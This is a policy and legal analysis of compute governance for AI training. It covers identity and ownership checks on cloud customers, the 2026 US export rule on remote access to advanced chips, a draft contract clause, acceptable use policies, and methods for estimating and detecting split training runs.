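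The framework also covers how current a user's affiliation is. An organisation can promise that a status such as "staff" or "student" matches its records from the past 31 days, or from the past working day. That period starts when the organisation updates its records, so a slow personnel office can leave a former employee with access for longer. REFEDS combines these claims into two profiles. Cappuccino is for low-risk research and requires the medium level, while Espresso is for services that need a verified identity and requires the high level. Both require an identifier that the organisation never gives to anyone else.

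A centre can learn, without seeing a passport, that a well-identified person recently worked at a certain university. But the framework applies only to living people, not to companies, and has no claim for nationality or funding.

A centre that must follow export rules needs to ask about nationality. Under its computing policy, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers at a US national laboratory, has long refused accounts to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The policy also prohibits work on its machines on behalf of people from those countries. Oak Ridge would refuse an Iranian citizen who works for a British university, whereas a test of a company's ultimate parent ignores the citizenship of the company's staff. China is not among the five countries, although it is in Country Group D:5.

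### A hidden sponsor and a hidden parent

A researcher at a respected university could use her allocation to secretly run jobs for a foreign company that pays her. She would qualify for Espresso, since her identity and job are real. A nationality check wouldn't stop her if she is a citizen of an accepted country. Oak Ridge's ban on work "on behalf of" others would cover a sponsor from one of the five countries, but the laboratory would first have to learn about the sponsor.

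Commercial know-your-customer (KYC) checks wouldn't do much better. The most useful one is checking where the money came from, and the researcher pays nothing for her allocation. The university may ask staff to declare outside income, but the framework gives it no way to pass that information on. The centre could ask for the same declaration when a project starts and whenever someone joins. A dishonest researcher might still lie, but the centre could then act on the false statement without having to prove who benefited from each job. The fixed size of the allocation also limits how much a sponsor can gain.

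A real company can also have a hidden parent. Suppose the start-up has engineers, an office and a plausible product, but a company in a restricted country supplied its $44 million and will receive the finished model. Research methods don't help here because the start-up vouches for its own staff, and it could do so truthfully at the high level while still concealing who controls it. A commercial check would confirm that the start-up is genuine, and an ownership chart might show only its founders and a fund.

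Megaspeed, the subsidiary of the Singapore company with the unlikely address, shows how hard it is to establish such links. It was once an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company and has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that its owner, Swiftdata, dates from October 2023 and that the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year.

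US officials suspect that chips have reached unauthorised Chinese buyers, and Singapore is investigating. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The Business Times describes a financial link that would not appear in a shareholding chart. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. If the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations, Apex would have a claim on the equipment. Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have financed billions of dollars of chip purchases through Apex, but Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. The pledge is better evidence because it appears in corporate records. It shows a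 financing arrangement but does not show that Alibaba owns or controls Megaspeed, and companies often pledge equipment for ordinary reasons.

A provider could find such a pledge by searching public records for every company in a customer's group, but it would need to know which countries to search. Asking the customer takes less work. The contract could require the start-up to declare its ultimate parent, anyone who supplied more than a tenth of the rental price, and anyone with a right to the chips or the finished model. The declaration should cover loans and guarantees as well as shares. A hidden parent could still have the start-up lie, but more people, perhaps including a lender or an auditor, would then have to sign false statements.

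### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Judging by banking, KYC can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. They reply that their scheme would affect few customers and mostly large providers, and that these customers already have the necessary documents for their banks. This reply is much weaker as a defense of the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign account. For the start-up, a $100,000 investigation would add about 0.2% to the price. Delay could cost more, since each idle day of the reservation wastes about $490,000, so the provider should finish its first check before the rental begins.

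Privacy is a harder problem. Egan and Heim note that a provider can run their scheme without seeing a customer's code or training data. But the provider would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of directors and owners, and governments might obtain them. Allison and Triolo describe concern among French AI experts that reports to Washington could expose trade secrets. They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while US cloud providers would only confirm that the reports had been made.

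SB 1047 partly addressed the personal data problem by letting cluster operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's. The REFEDS approach could also reduce how much data providers hold. A bank or specialist firm could check the owners' documents and give the provider only the result and the names it needs for screening. The provider would then depend on that firm's checks, as a computing centre depends on a university's.

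Some commenters warned the Commerce Department that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if the department could restrict their accounts. Egan and Heim accept that strict rules in one country could push customers who value privacy towards places with weaker rules, and they want the US to agree common standards with its allies. As a last resort, they say, the US could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused. Allison and Triolo are wary of the US acting alone, because that could strengthen Europeans who want to favour local clouds over American ones.

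The November 2026 rule gives customers less reason to move to a foreign provider, because foreign data centres with covered chips are also expected to check their customers (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A customer could still look for a provider whose chips fall outside the rule, but would then have to train its model on different hardware.

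## The US rule on remote access and the duties it passes down the contract chain

The location of a customer's ultimate parent can now decide whether a foreign data centre needs a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, made this change in its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

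The rule puts its duties on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including data-centre operators. A start-up that only rents chips does not need to apply for a licence. But the companies above it in the contract chain need to know who owns it and whom it works for, and they will use their contracts to find out.

### How renting escaped the export controls

US export controls traditionally applied to goods, software and technology sent abroad, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. BIS therefore advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

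This advice became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, but did not say whether the ban covered renting.

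The Biden administration's broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. It would also have set caps for many other countries and separately controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists an exemption for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, the export rules' measure of a chip's power) per recipient each year. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. BIS now focuses less on how many chips each country has and more on who rents them.

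### What section 744.24 covers

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the sender knows that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with computing power above 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

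An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The start-up's 8,192 chips come to about 130 million, almost 11 times the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s would also exceed it. Because the threshold is fixed, it will cover smaller clusters as chips improve, unless BIS raises it. It also measures capacity rather than use, so on a plain reading, renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds it but renting 700 for a year does not.

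The rule applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent the same 8,192 chips in Texas without triggering section 744.24. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for data centres that US companies operate abroad.

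If the start-up is American-owned, has its cluster in Norway and uses it only for its own work, nobody needs a licence under section 744.24. If the cluster were in Malaysia, the chip seller might need a licence regardless of who the customers were, because the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller sends monthly reports to BIS.

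An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. BIS counts all the capacity in "linked data centres", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must also add together the chips used by separate customers. Ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold separately but above it together. Until BIS clarifies the point, the cautious course is to add them up.

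### When the use changes but the chips stay where they are

Export controls usually apply when something moves. Under section 744.24, BIS also treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for certain changes within one foreign country. This applies even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator.

If a Shanghai company bought the start-up in the third week of its training run, the Norwegian cluster would begin to serve a restricted company. Once the operator knew of the purchase, it would need a licence to continue, even if another firm had imported the chips. "Knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so the operator could not safely ignore newspaper reports of the sale.

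An operator therefore has to track ownership throughout a rental and keep a running total of the capacity that restricted companies can use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve these companies from the rest. That would make the total easier to prove but leave machines idle when demand in one group fell.

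The 2023 control still applies as well. BIS now reads "for an entity" to include cases where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. The two controls catch different arrangements, as these examples with H100s show:

| Data centre | Rented to restricted companies | Aggregate TPP | Section 744.24 | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 8,192, to one company | 130 million | Licence needed | Not triggered |
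| 1,000 chips | 600, to one company | 9.5 million | Below threshold | Licence needed |
| 10,000 chips | 700, to one company | 11.1 million | Below threshold | Not triggered |
| 10,000 chips | 100 each, to ten companies | 15.8 million in total | Unclear | Not triggered |

### The duties, from the chip seller downwards

A seller that ships chips without a licence must give the buyer a notice. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that supplying restricted companies above the threshold will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The seller must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's KYC guidance, as an earlier National Law Review article explains. The notice makes it hard for an operator to claim later that it did not know the rule.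 Renting out the chips does not transfer them to the customer, so the operator probably has no matching duty to notify the reseller or the start-up, though it can do so in the contract.

BIS also expects the seller to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre operator's KYC checks on its customers. These checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

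This question is broader than the licence test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If an investor living in Shanghai owned 10% of the start-up, the operator's check should find the stake, but the stake alone would not give the start-up a Chinese ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that BIS appears to read "ultimate parent" as including control as well as ownership. A small investor who can veto the budget could therefore matter more than a larger one who has no say in how the company is run.

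Research centres outside the United States may have to make the same check if they hold enough covered chips. A federated login usually identifies the user's home organisation, which makes the check easier. However, section 744.24 refers to companies, so it is uncertain whether it covers a Chinese university.

If the data centre operator cannot or will not answer the chip seller's questions, BIS treats this as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. This applies even when the operator is honest but cannot answer because the start-up's reseller will not say who its customer is. The operator's next delivery may then be at risk, even if the chips are meant for customers who have never dealt with that reseller.

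BIS gave data centres that were already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant volume". Jones Day treats it as anything above 12 million TPP, which is the natural reading, but WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

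If the 90 days work as a grace period, the rule would have little effect on short rentals already under way. A 90-day training run that began before 19 November would finish by the deadline. Operators with contracts lasting several years would be affected more, since a licence could take longer than three months and approval is not guaranteed. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

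No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as shopping sites and social media do. It must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, and WilmerHale says the definition excludes systems that generate new content. A Chinese retailer could rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to choose which shoes to show each visitor, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to write the product descriptions. Operators will struggle to check this without looking at the customer's work, so they will have to rely largely on what the customer declares.

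### Customers who train models for someone else

A company that has no restricted owners can still bring its provider under the rule. In the preamble, BIS extends the control to cases where the exporter knows that a data centre's customer is training a model for a restricted company, taking part in such training or supplying models to one. (The text calls these "SI models", for "Super Intelligence", but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the term covers what most people call artificial intelligence.)

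If the drug company that fine-tunes the start-up's model on the rented chips has its ultimate parent in Shanghai, the cloud provider is giving computing power to a restricted company two contracts away. The 64 chips used for fine-tuning would total only about a million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold, but the provider would still need to know about the parent because other customers might take the total over the threshold.

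The words "providing SI models to" are harder to apply. Suppose the start-up trains its model for general sale and one of its first customers is a Chinese bank. BIS could argue that the whole cluster, all 130 million TPP, was used partly for the bank. The start-up could reply that it built the model for everyone and would have used the same chips without the bank's order. The preamble does not distinguish a model made to order from a general product, or specify how much of the cluster would count. A provider that wants certainty will ask about planned customers before the training run starts.

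Existing contracts may not give the provider the right to ask this, especially negotiated ones such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave, which limits the data CoreWeave may collect. Confidentiality terms may also stop an operator from passing a customer's ownership details to a chip seller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that companies may have to amend both the contracts data centres use to sell capacity to customers and the terms those customers use with their own customers.

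### A draft flow-down clause for the reseller

The cloud provider could put the following clause in its contract with the start-up's reseller. In it, "Restricted Company" has the meaning given in section 744.24, and "Customer" means the start-up.

1. **Declaration.** Before the Provider hands over the machines, the Customer shall name its ultimate parent and the country of the parent's headquarters. It shall also declare any ownership or control, direct or indirect, by persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
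2. **Restricted work.** The Customer shall not use the machines to give a Restricted Company computing power, to train or help train a model for one, or to train a model that it plans to supply to one, unless the Provider has agreed in writing and any necessary licence is in force.
3. **Changes.** The Customer shall report any change to its declaration ten business days before the change takes effect. If it could not have known by then, it shall report within one business day of learning of the change.
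4. **Evidence.** The Reseller shall check the declaration against ownership records, keep both for five years and give them to the Provider within two business days of a request.
5. **Disclosure.** The Provider may give the declaration and the result of the check to BIS and, in confidence, to its chip suppliers. This clause gives nobody a right to see the Customer's model, code or training data.
6. **Unanswered questions.** If the Customer does not answer a question about ownership or restricted work within five business days, the Provider may refuse to start or extend the service until it does.
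7. **Flow-down.** The Reseller shall put paragraphs 1 to 6 in its contract with the Customer. The Customer shall put the same duties in its contract with anyone whom it allows to use the machines or for whom it trains a model. Each of these contracts shall let the Provider enforce the duties directly.

The clause applies to customers of any size. A customer with 100 chips cannot tell whether it will push the data centre over the threshold, because it does not know what the other customers rent. Only the operator can add up the total, so it needs a declaration from every customer.

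Paragraph 2 covers models that the start-up plans to supply to a restricted company, but not an unexpected sale a year later. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows at the time, and a provider cannot know about a sale that nobody has yet planned. Some providers may want a longer ban to be safe, but the start-up should resist that because it would give a company that rents it compute for 90 days a lasting say over who can buy the model.

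The right of direct enforcement matters because there may be no contract between the provider and the start-up. Without this right, the provider could only complain to the reseller, which might not want to lose the sale. The right's effect depends on the law that governs each contract, so the provider could instead ask the start-up to sign a short separate promise. In return, the start-up could reasonably ask for limits on paragraph 5. A chip seller needs evidence that the check covered ownership, but it has little use for the home addresses of the start-up's investors.

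### The January rule and what neither rule asks

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relaxed a different part of its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. The rule also includes know-your-customer (KYC) conditions.

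The January policy made KYC checks part of the case for granting a licence to send chips to China, whereas under the November rule exporters used them to show that they did not need a licence, because no restricted company would use too much of a data centre outside China. A seller with poor records could therefore have an application refused under the January policy, while under the November rule BIS could presume that it knowingly broke the law.

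The H200, which Nvidia sold to China under licence for a time, has the same TPP as the H100. The US government was willing to consider letting a Chinese company own these chips in China, but ten months later it required a licence for the company to rent 758 of them in Norway. The policies are easier to reconcile if the main concern is control, since BIS can attach conditions to a licence but could not attach any to an unlicensed rental.

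Section 744.24 restricts who can get computing power but doesn't regulate how safely they use it. The American-owned start-up can train on 130 million TPP without testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and its provider has no reason under the section to ask. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would still need a licence for the same cluster. BIS might consider such testing when it reviews an application, but none of the duties on sellers or operators requires it. The section also doesn't require the start-up to protect its finished model from theft. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the export control on model weights, so a trained model may face fewer restrictions than the chips used to train it.

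### Conditions that Nvidia and its sellers reportedly set

Chip sellers can refuse customers for their own reasons, and press reports from November 2026 suggest that they went further than the law requires. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* relays a slightly different account from CNBC, in which Nvidia indicated that it would not sell to customers that rented more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies.

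A provider could pass the test based on chips but fail the one based on revenue if its Chinese customers paid higher prices, for example by using 45% of its chips while bringing in 55% of its revenue. The limit on chips closely matches BIS's reading of the 2023 control, although BIS considers each data centre separately and Nvidia's reported condition applied to its customer's whole business.

After BIS announced the new rule, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly became much stricter, telling neoclouds that they could not buy more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. This claim comes from a CNBC report, summarised in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, and rests on two anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* adds that neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded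 to CNBC. The reports are plausible, but they do not establish that every seller applies the condition or that Nvidia ordered it.

A chip seller would have a good reason to prefer a complete ban on Chinese customers. The law allows a data centre to rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence under section 744.24, but the seller would need to trust the operator's count, including any linked sites. A promise to have no Chinese customers is easier to check. A complete ban also shuts out small Chinese businesses that the US government chose not to restrict, and they cannot apply to a chip seller for a licence. A provider may therefore ask the start-up for a stricter promise than the draft clause contains, and may refuse to let it serve the Chinese bank under any conditions.

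### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the quote from TechCrunch. That description fits new shipments fairly well, because export law already lets BIS restrict what buyers do with American goods, and a seller that ships chips to a data centre is still exporting goods.

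It fits less well when the chips are already abroad and only the customer changes. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service by foreign companies, which its earlier guidance had placed outside the rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. A company challenging the rule in court would surely cite both the guidance and the request to Congress. BIS could answer that the licence is for the chips' change of use and not for the service, but that difference is hard to see when an operator has owned its chips for two years.

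BIS's claims about earlier deployments are even more open to challenge, and Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable". BIS says the 2023 control always covered data centres where a restricted company was the main remote user, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 guidance have a reasonable complaint, although that guidance concerned computing services in general and came years before the 2023 control. If an operator with a restricted company as its main remote user reports itself, it concedes a point that a court might decide in its favour.

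The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about authority for the future. According to Mint, it would let the Commerce Department regulate access to cloud computing much as it regulates hardware exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by late November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

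A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill could help a provider that suspects a customer of hiding a Chinese parent company but worries that reporting the customer would breach their contract.

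The start-up's contract has to work while these questions remain open. Comments close on 19 January, partway through a 90-day run that began in December, and BIS may revise the rule after that. The flow-down clause could therefore refer to section 744.24 "as amended", so the parties need not renegotiate if BIS changes the threshold. The start-up should ask for one exception: if an amendment makes its declared work unlawful without a licence, the provider should promptly apply for one and refund any days the start-up cannot use the machines.

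## Stated purpose and measured use

A provider may know who owns a start-up but not what the start-up is doing with the chips it rents. The provider can ask for a statement of purpose before the rental and compare it with the chips' measured use during the rental. Research centres have long asked for such statements. Commercial providers already collect most of the measurements needed for this comparison, but their published rules focus on what customers must not do.

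### Research time for an approved project

A research proposal still binds a project's members after the reviewers approve it. ACCESS, the US allocation programme, lets them do only work "consistent with the stated allocation request goals" and with the conditions of the approved project. If a doctoral student on a protein-folding project uses some of the project's computing time to train a chatbot, the student has broken the rules, even if the chatbot is legal and harmless.

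ACCESS awards time for open research intended for publication, and for education and training. It forbids use for financial gain, so the start-up could not train a commercial model this way. Researchers must also credit ACCESS and the machines they used in their publications, so outsiders can roughly compare what a project promised with what it produced.

Users also cannot easily hide work by spreading it over several accounts. Each person may have only one ACCESS identity, and the programme merges or cancels duplicates. Users may not let other people, or automated processes they did not start themselves, work through their accounts. ACCESS uses its logs for accounting, monitoring and security, and may share them with cooperating organisations for the same purposes.

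The AUP is less clear about changes of plan, which are common in research. It has no procedure of its own for reporting new goals and doesn't specify how far a project can depart from its proposal before the work stops being "consistent" with it. In practice, the principal investigator will often have to decide.

### Commercial lists of forbidden uses

A cloud customer can usually do anything the contract does not forbid. In its master agreement with Meta, CoreWeave grants access "solely for Customer's business operations", which covers almost any use a company would have for computing. The acceptable use policy (AUP) sets most of the practical limits.

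AWS's policy, last updated in July 2021, forbids six uses. Customers may not use the services for "any illegal or fraudulent activity", to violate other people's rights, or to encourage violence, terrorism "or other serious harm". They also may not promote child sexual exploitation, attack computers or networks, or send spam.

Google has nine prohibitions that apply to all its cloud services. Many, such as the bans on illegal activity and spam, resemble those of AWS. Google also forbids customers to distribute "viruses, worms, Trojan horses, corrupted files, hoaxes", to interfere with its equipment, or to reverse-engineer its services in search of weaknesses.

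CoreWeave's standard policy, from September 2021, is longer but similar. It covers illegal or abusive content, security violations and network abuse. One item is "Mining any cryptocurrency without explicit written permission."

None of the three mentions training large AI models. Google mentions AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, only to say that its policy applies to them. The companies may leave training out because it is a large part of what they sell. This is a more likely reason than the age of the texts. The AWS and CoreWeave texts are older than ChatGPT, but Nebius, a neocloud, published its current policy in March 2025 and does not mention training either.

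CoreWeave's rule on cryptocurrency mining is a useful precedent because it requires advance approval for a lawful activity. A provider could require the same approval for very large training runs without changing how its contract works.

Under the present lists, the start-up could tell its provider that it was building a translation model and then train a model of viruses. The new work would probably not breach the AUP unless it was illegal or encouraged serious harm. A false statement might breach another term, but only if the provider had asked for a statement.

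Some providers nevertheless keep strong powers to investigate. After any violation of its acceptable use policy, Nebius may copy the memory of a customer's virtual machines, which could contain training data or parts of a model. A customer could therefore face a very intrusive inspection over a minor breach without ever having to state what it uses its chips for.

### What a provider can see without reading data

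Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to define five groups of information that could help a provider check a customer's work.

| Information | What it helps to show | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Yes, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
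| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the machines are busy and working together | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips and memory in each machine | How much computing a job did | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | What the model is learning | No | – |

The network's layout shows which machines can exchange data quickly enough to work on one model. Traffic in and out of the cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere are part of the same work. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between them and little traffic to the internet. A finished model that serves the public has more outside traffic, and its load changes with demand.

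Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, using measurements from more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt this result would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake led a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

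In their suggested process, the provider therefore lists the clusters it rents out that are large enough for advanced training and asks each customer on such a cluster what the work is. It checks the answer against the measurements and follows up when the two disagree or the measurements are unclear. This resembles an ACCESS allocation, except that nobody judges whether the work deserves the computing time.

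### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider can estimate the number of operations (FLOP) with one multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it can do in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves in practice. Chips run below their peak rate because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

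The H100's peak rate follows from its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so dividing by 16 gives about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the start-up's run comes to:

8,192 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows from its own records how many chips ran, for how many seconds, and their peak rate, but utilisation is uncertain. At 20% utilisation the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 60% about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Even at 100%, which is impossible, the start-up could do only 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit numbers, so billing records alone can show that such a run stays below 10²⁶.

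A provider can narrow the range with what Heim and colleagues call empirical measurements. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips carry out, but reading these counters may require the manufacturer's software. Power use is easier to measure and clearly separates busy chips from idle ones, but it is not strictly proportional to the work done.

The estimate also includes any experiments and failed attempts. The provider could separate these from the final run only by looking at how the load changed over time or by asking the customer.

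Bit length also affects the count, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. A run of the same length at the same utilisation would then count as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates can also differ because people assume different peak rates. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak rate of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At the rate used here, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A contract that specifies a number of operations should therefore state the peak rate and bit length used to calculate it.

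### Two thresholds that catch different customers

The US rule on remote access uses aggregate TPP, which measures how fast a group of chips can compute. Laws on AI models often use FLOP instead, a measure of how much computing a customer has done. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

It takes 758 H100s to just exceed the US threshold of 12 million TPP. Together they can do 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second at peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷ at 40% utilisation. At the lower rate, a customer would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but could reach it in about 193 days with 8-bit numbers.

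The two thresholds can therefore give opposite answers about the same customer. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | FLOP | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 for one day | 12.7 million | 2.7 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| 700 for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 8,192 for 30 days | 130 million | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
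| 8,192 for 90 days | 130 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

A provider can apply the TPP threshold on the day it signs the contract, because it needs only the number and type of chips. To apply a FLOP threshold, it has to keep counting the operations a customer runs and know whether they all went into one model. A customer can also try to stay below a FLOP threshold by splitting its work into smaller parts.

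### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch such splitting with information that they mostly have already. Their case rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host the training of the most advanced models.
2. Providers can record how much computing each job uses, how fast its machines communicate and how much data it sends elsewhere.
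3. Providers check their customers' identities.
4. Providers report large jobs, and who runs them, to one another or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Under the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist regard a detection method as good enough if a developer can escape notice only by training for three years or more, because the most advanced models will have improved by then.

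They describe three ways to hide a training run. A developer can train in stages under different accounts or with different providers. It can also train in several places at once, with each site working on different data and regularly sending updates to the others. Or it can disguise the run, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like a public service.

Their method first sorts each job. If the customer declares the job as training, the provider accepts the declaration. Otherwise the provider compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. The provider classifies the job as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because one job may be only a fragment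 of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

The second step is to add up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, someone should inspect the customer.

The rate limit makes it harder to evade the terms by splitting a training run between companies. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. The start-up's cluster runs at three times that rate. If the start-up trained for 45 days under one company's name and 45 under another's, each half would contain only 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but both would exceed the rate limit from the first day, even if the provider did not know that the companies were connected.

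Splitting the work across sites at once is harder to detect. Suppose 16 companies each rent 512 chips from different providers. Each would run at less than a fifth of the rate limit. The second step groups jobs by customer, so it would not combine their jobs unless identity checks had revealed a common owner.

Seferis and Fist rely here on the traffic between sites. In ordinary training, each site would have to send data comparable in size to the whole model after every step. They cite experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but only with models of up to a billion parameters and four servers of eight chips each. They expect even a 1,000-fold reduction to leave a large, regular pattern that a provider could recognise.

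That may be too optimistic. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, might take 100,000 steps over 90 days. With 500 times less communication, each site would send 200 gigabytes about every 11 hours, or 40 terabytes in total. A provider could see this traffic, but a customer that regularly backs up its model to another cloud might produce much the same pattern. The experiments also date from 2023 and 2024, so providers would need to check how much the technique has improved since then.

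Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if sites can train almost independently. For example, a developer could train separate parts of a model, called experts, at different sites and combine them only at the end. Researchers have tried this on a small scale.

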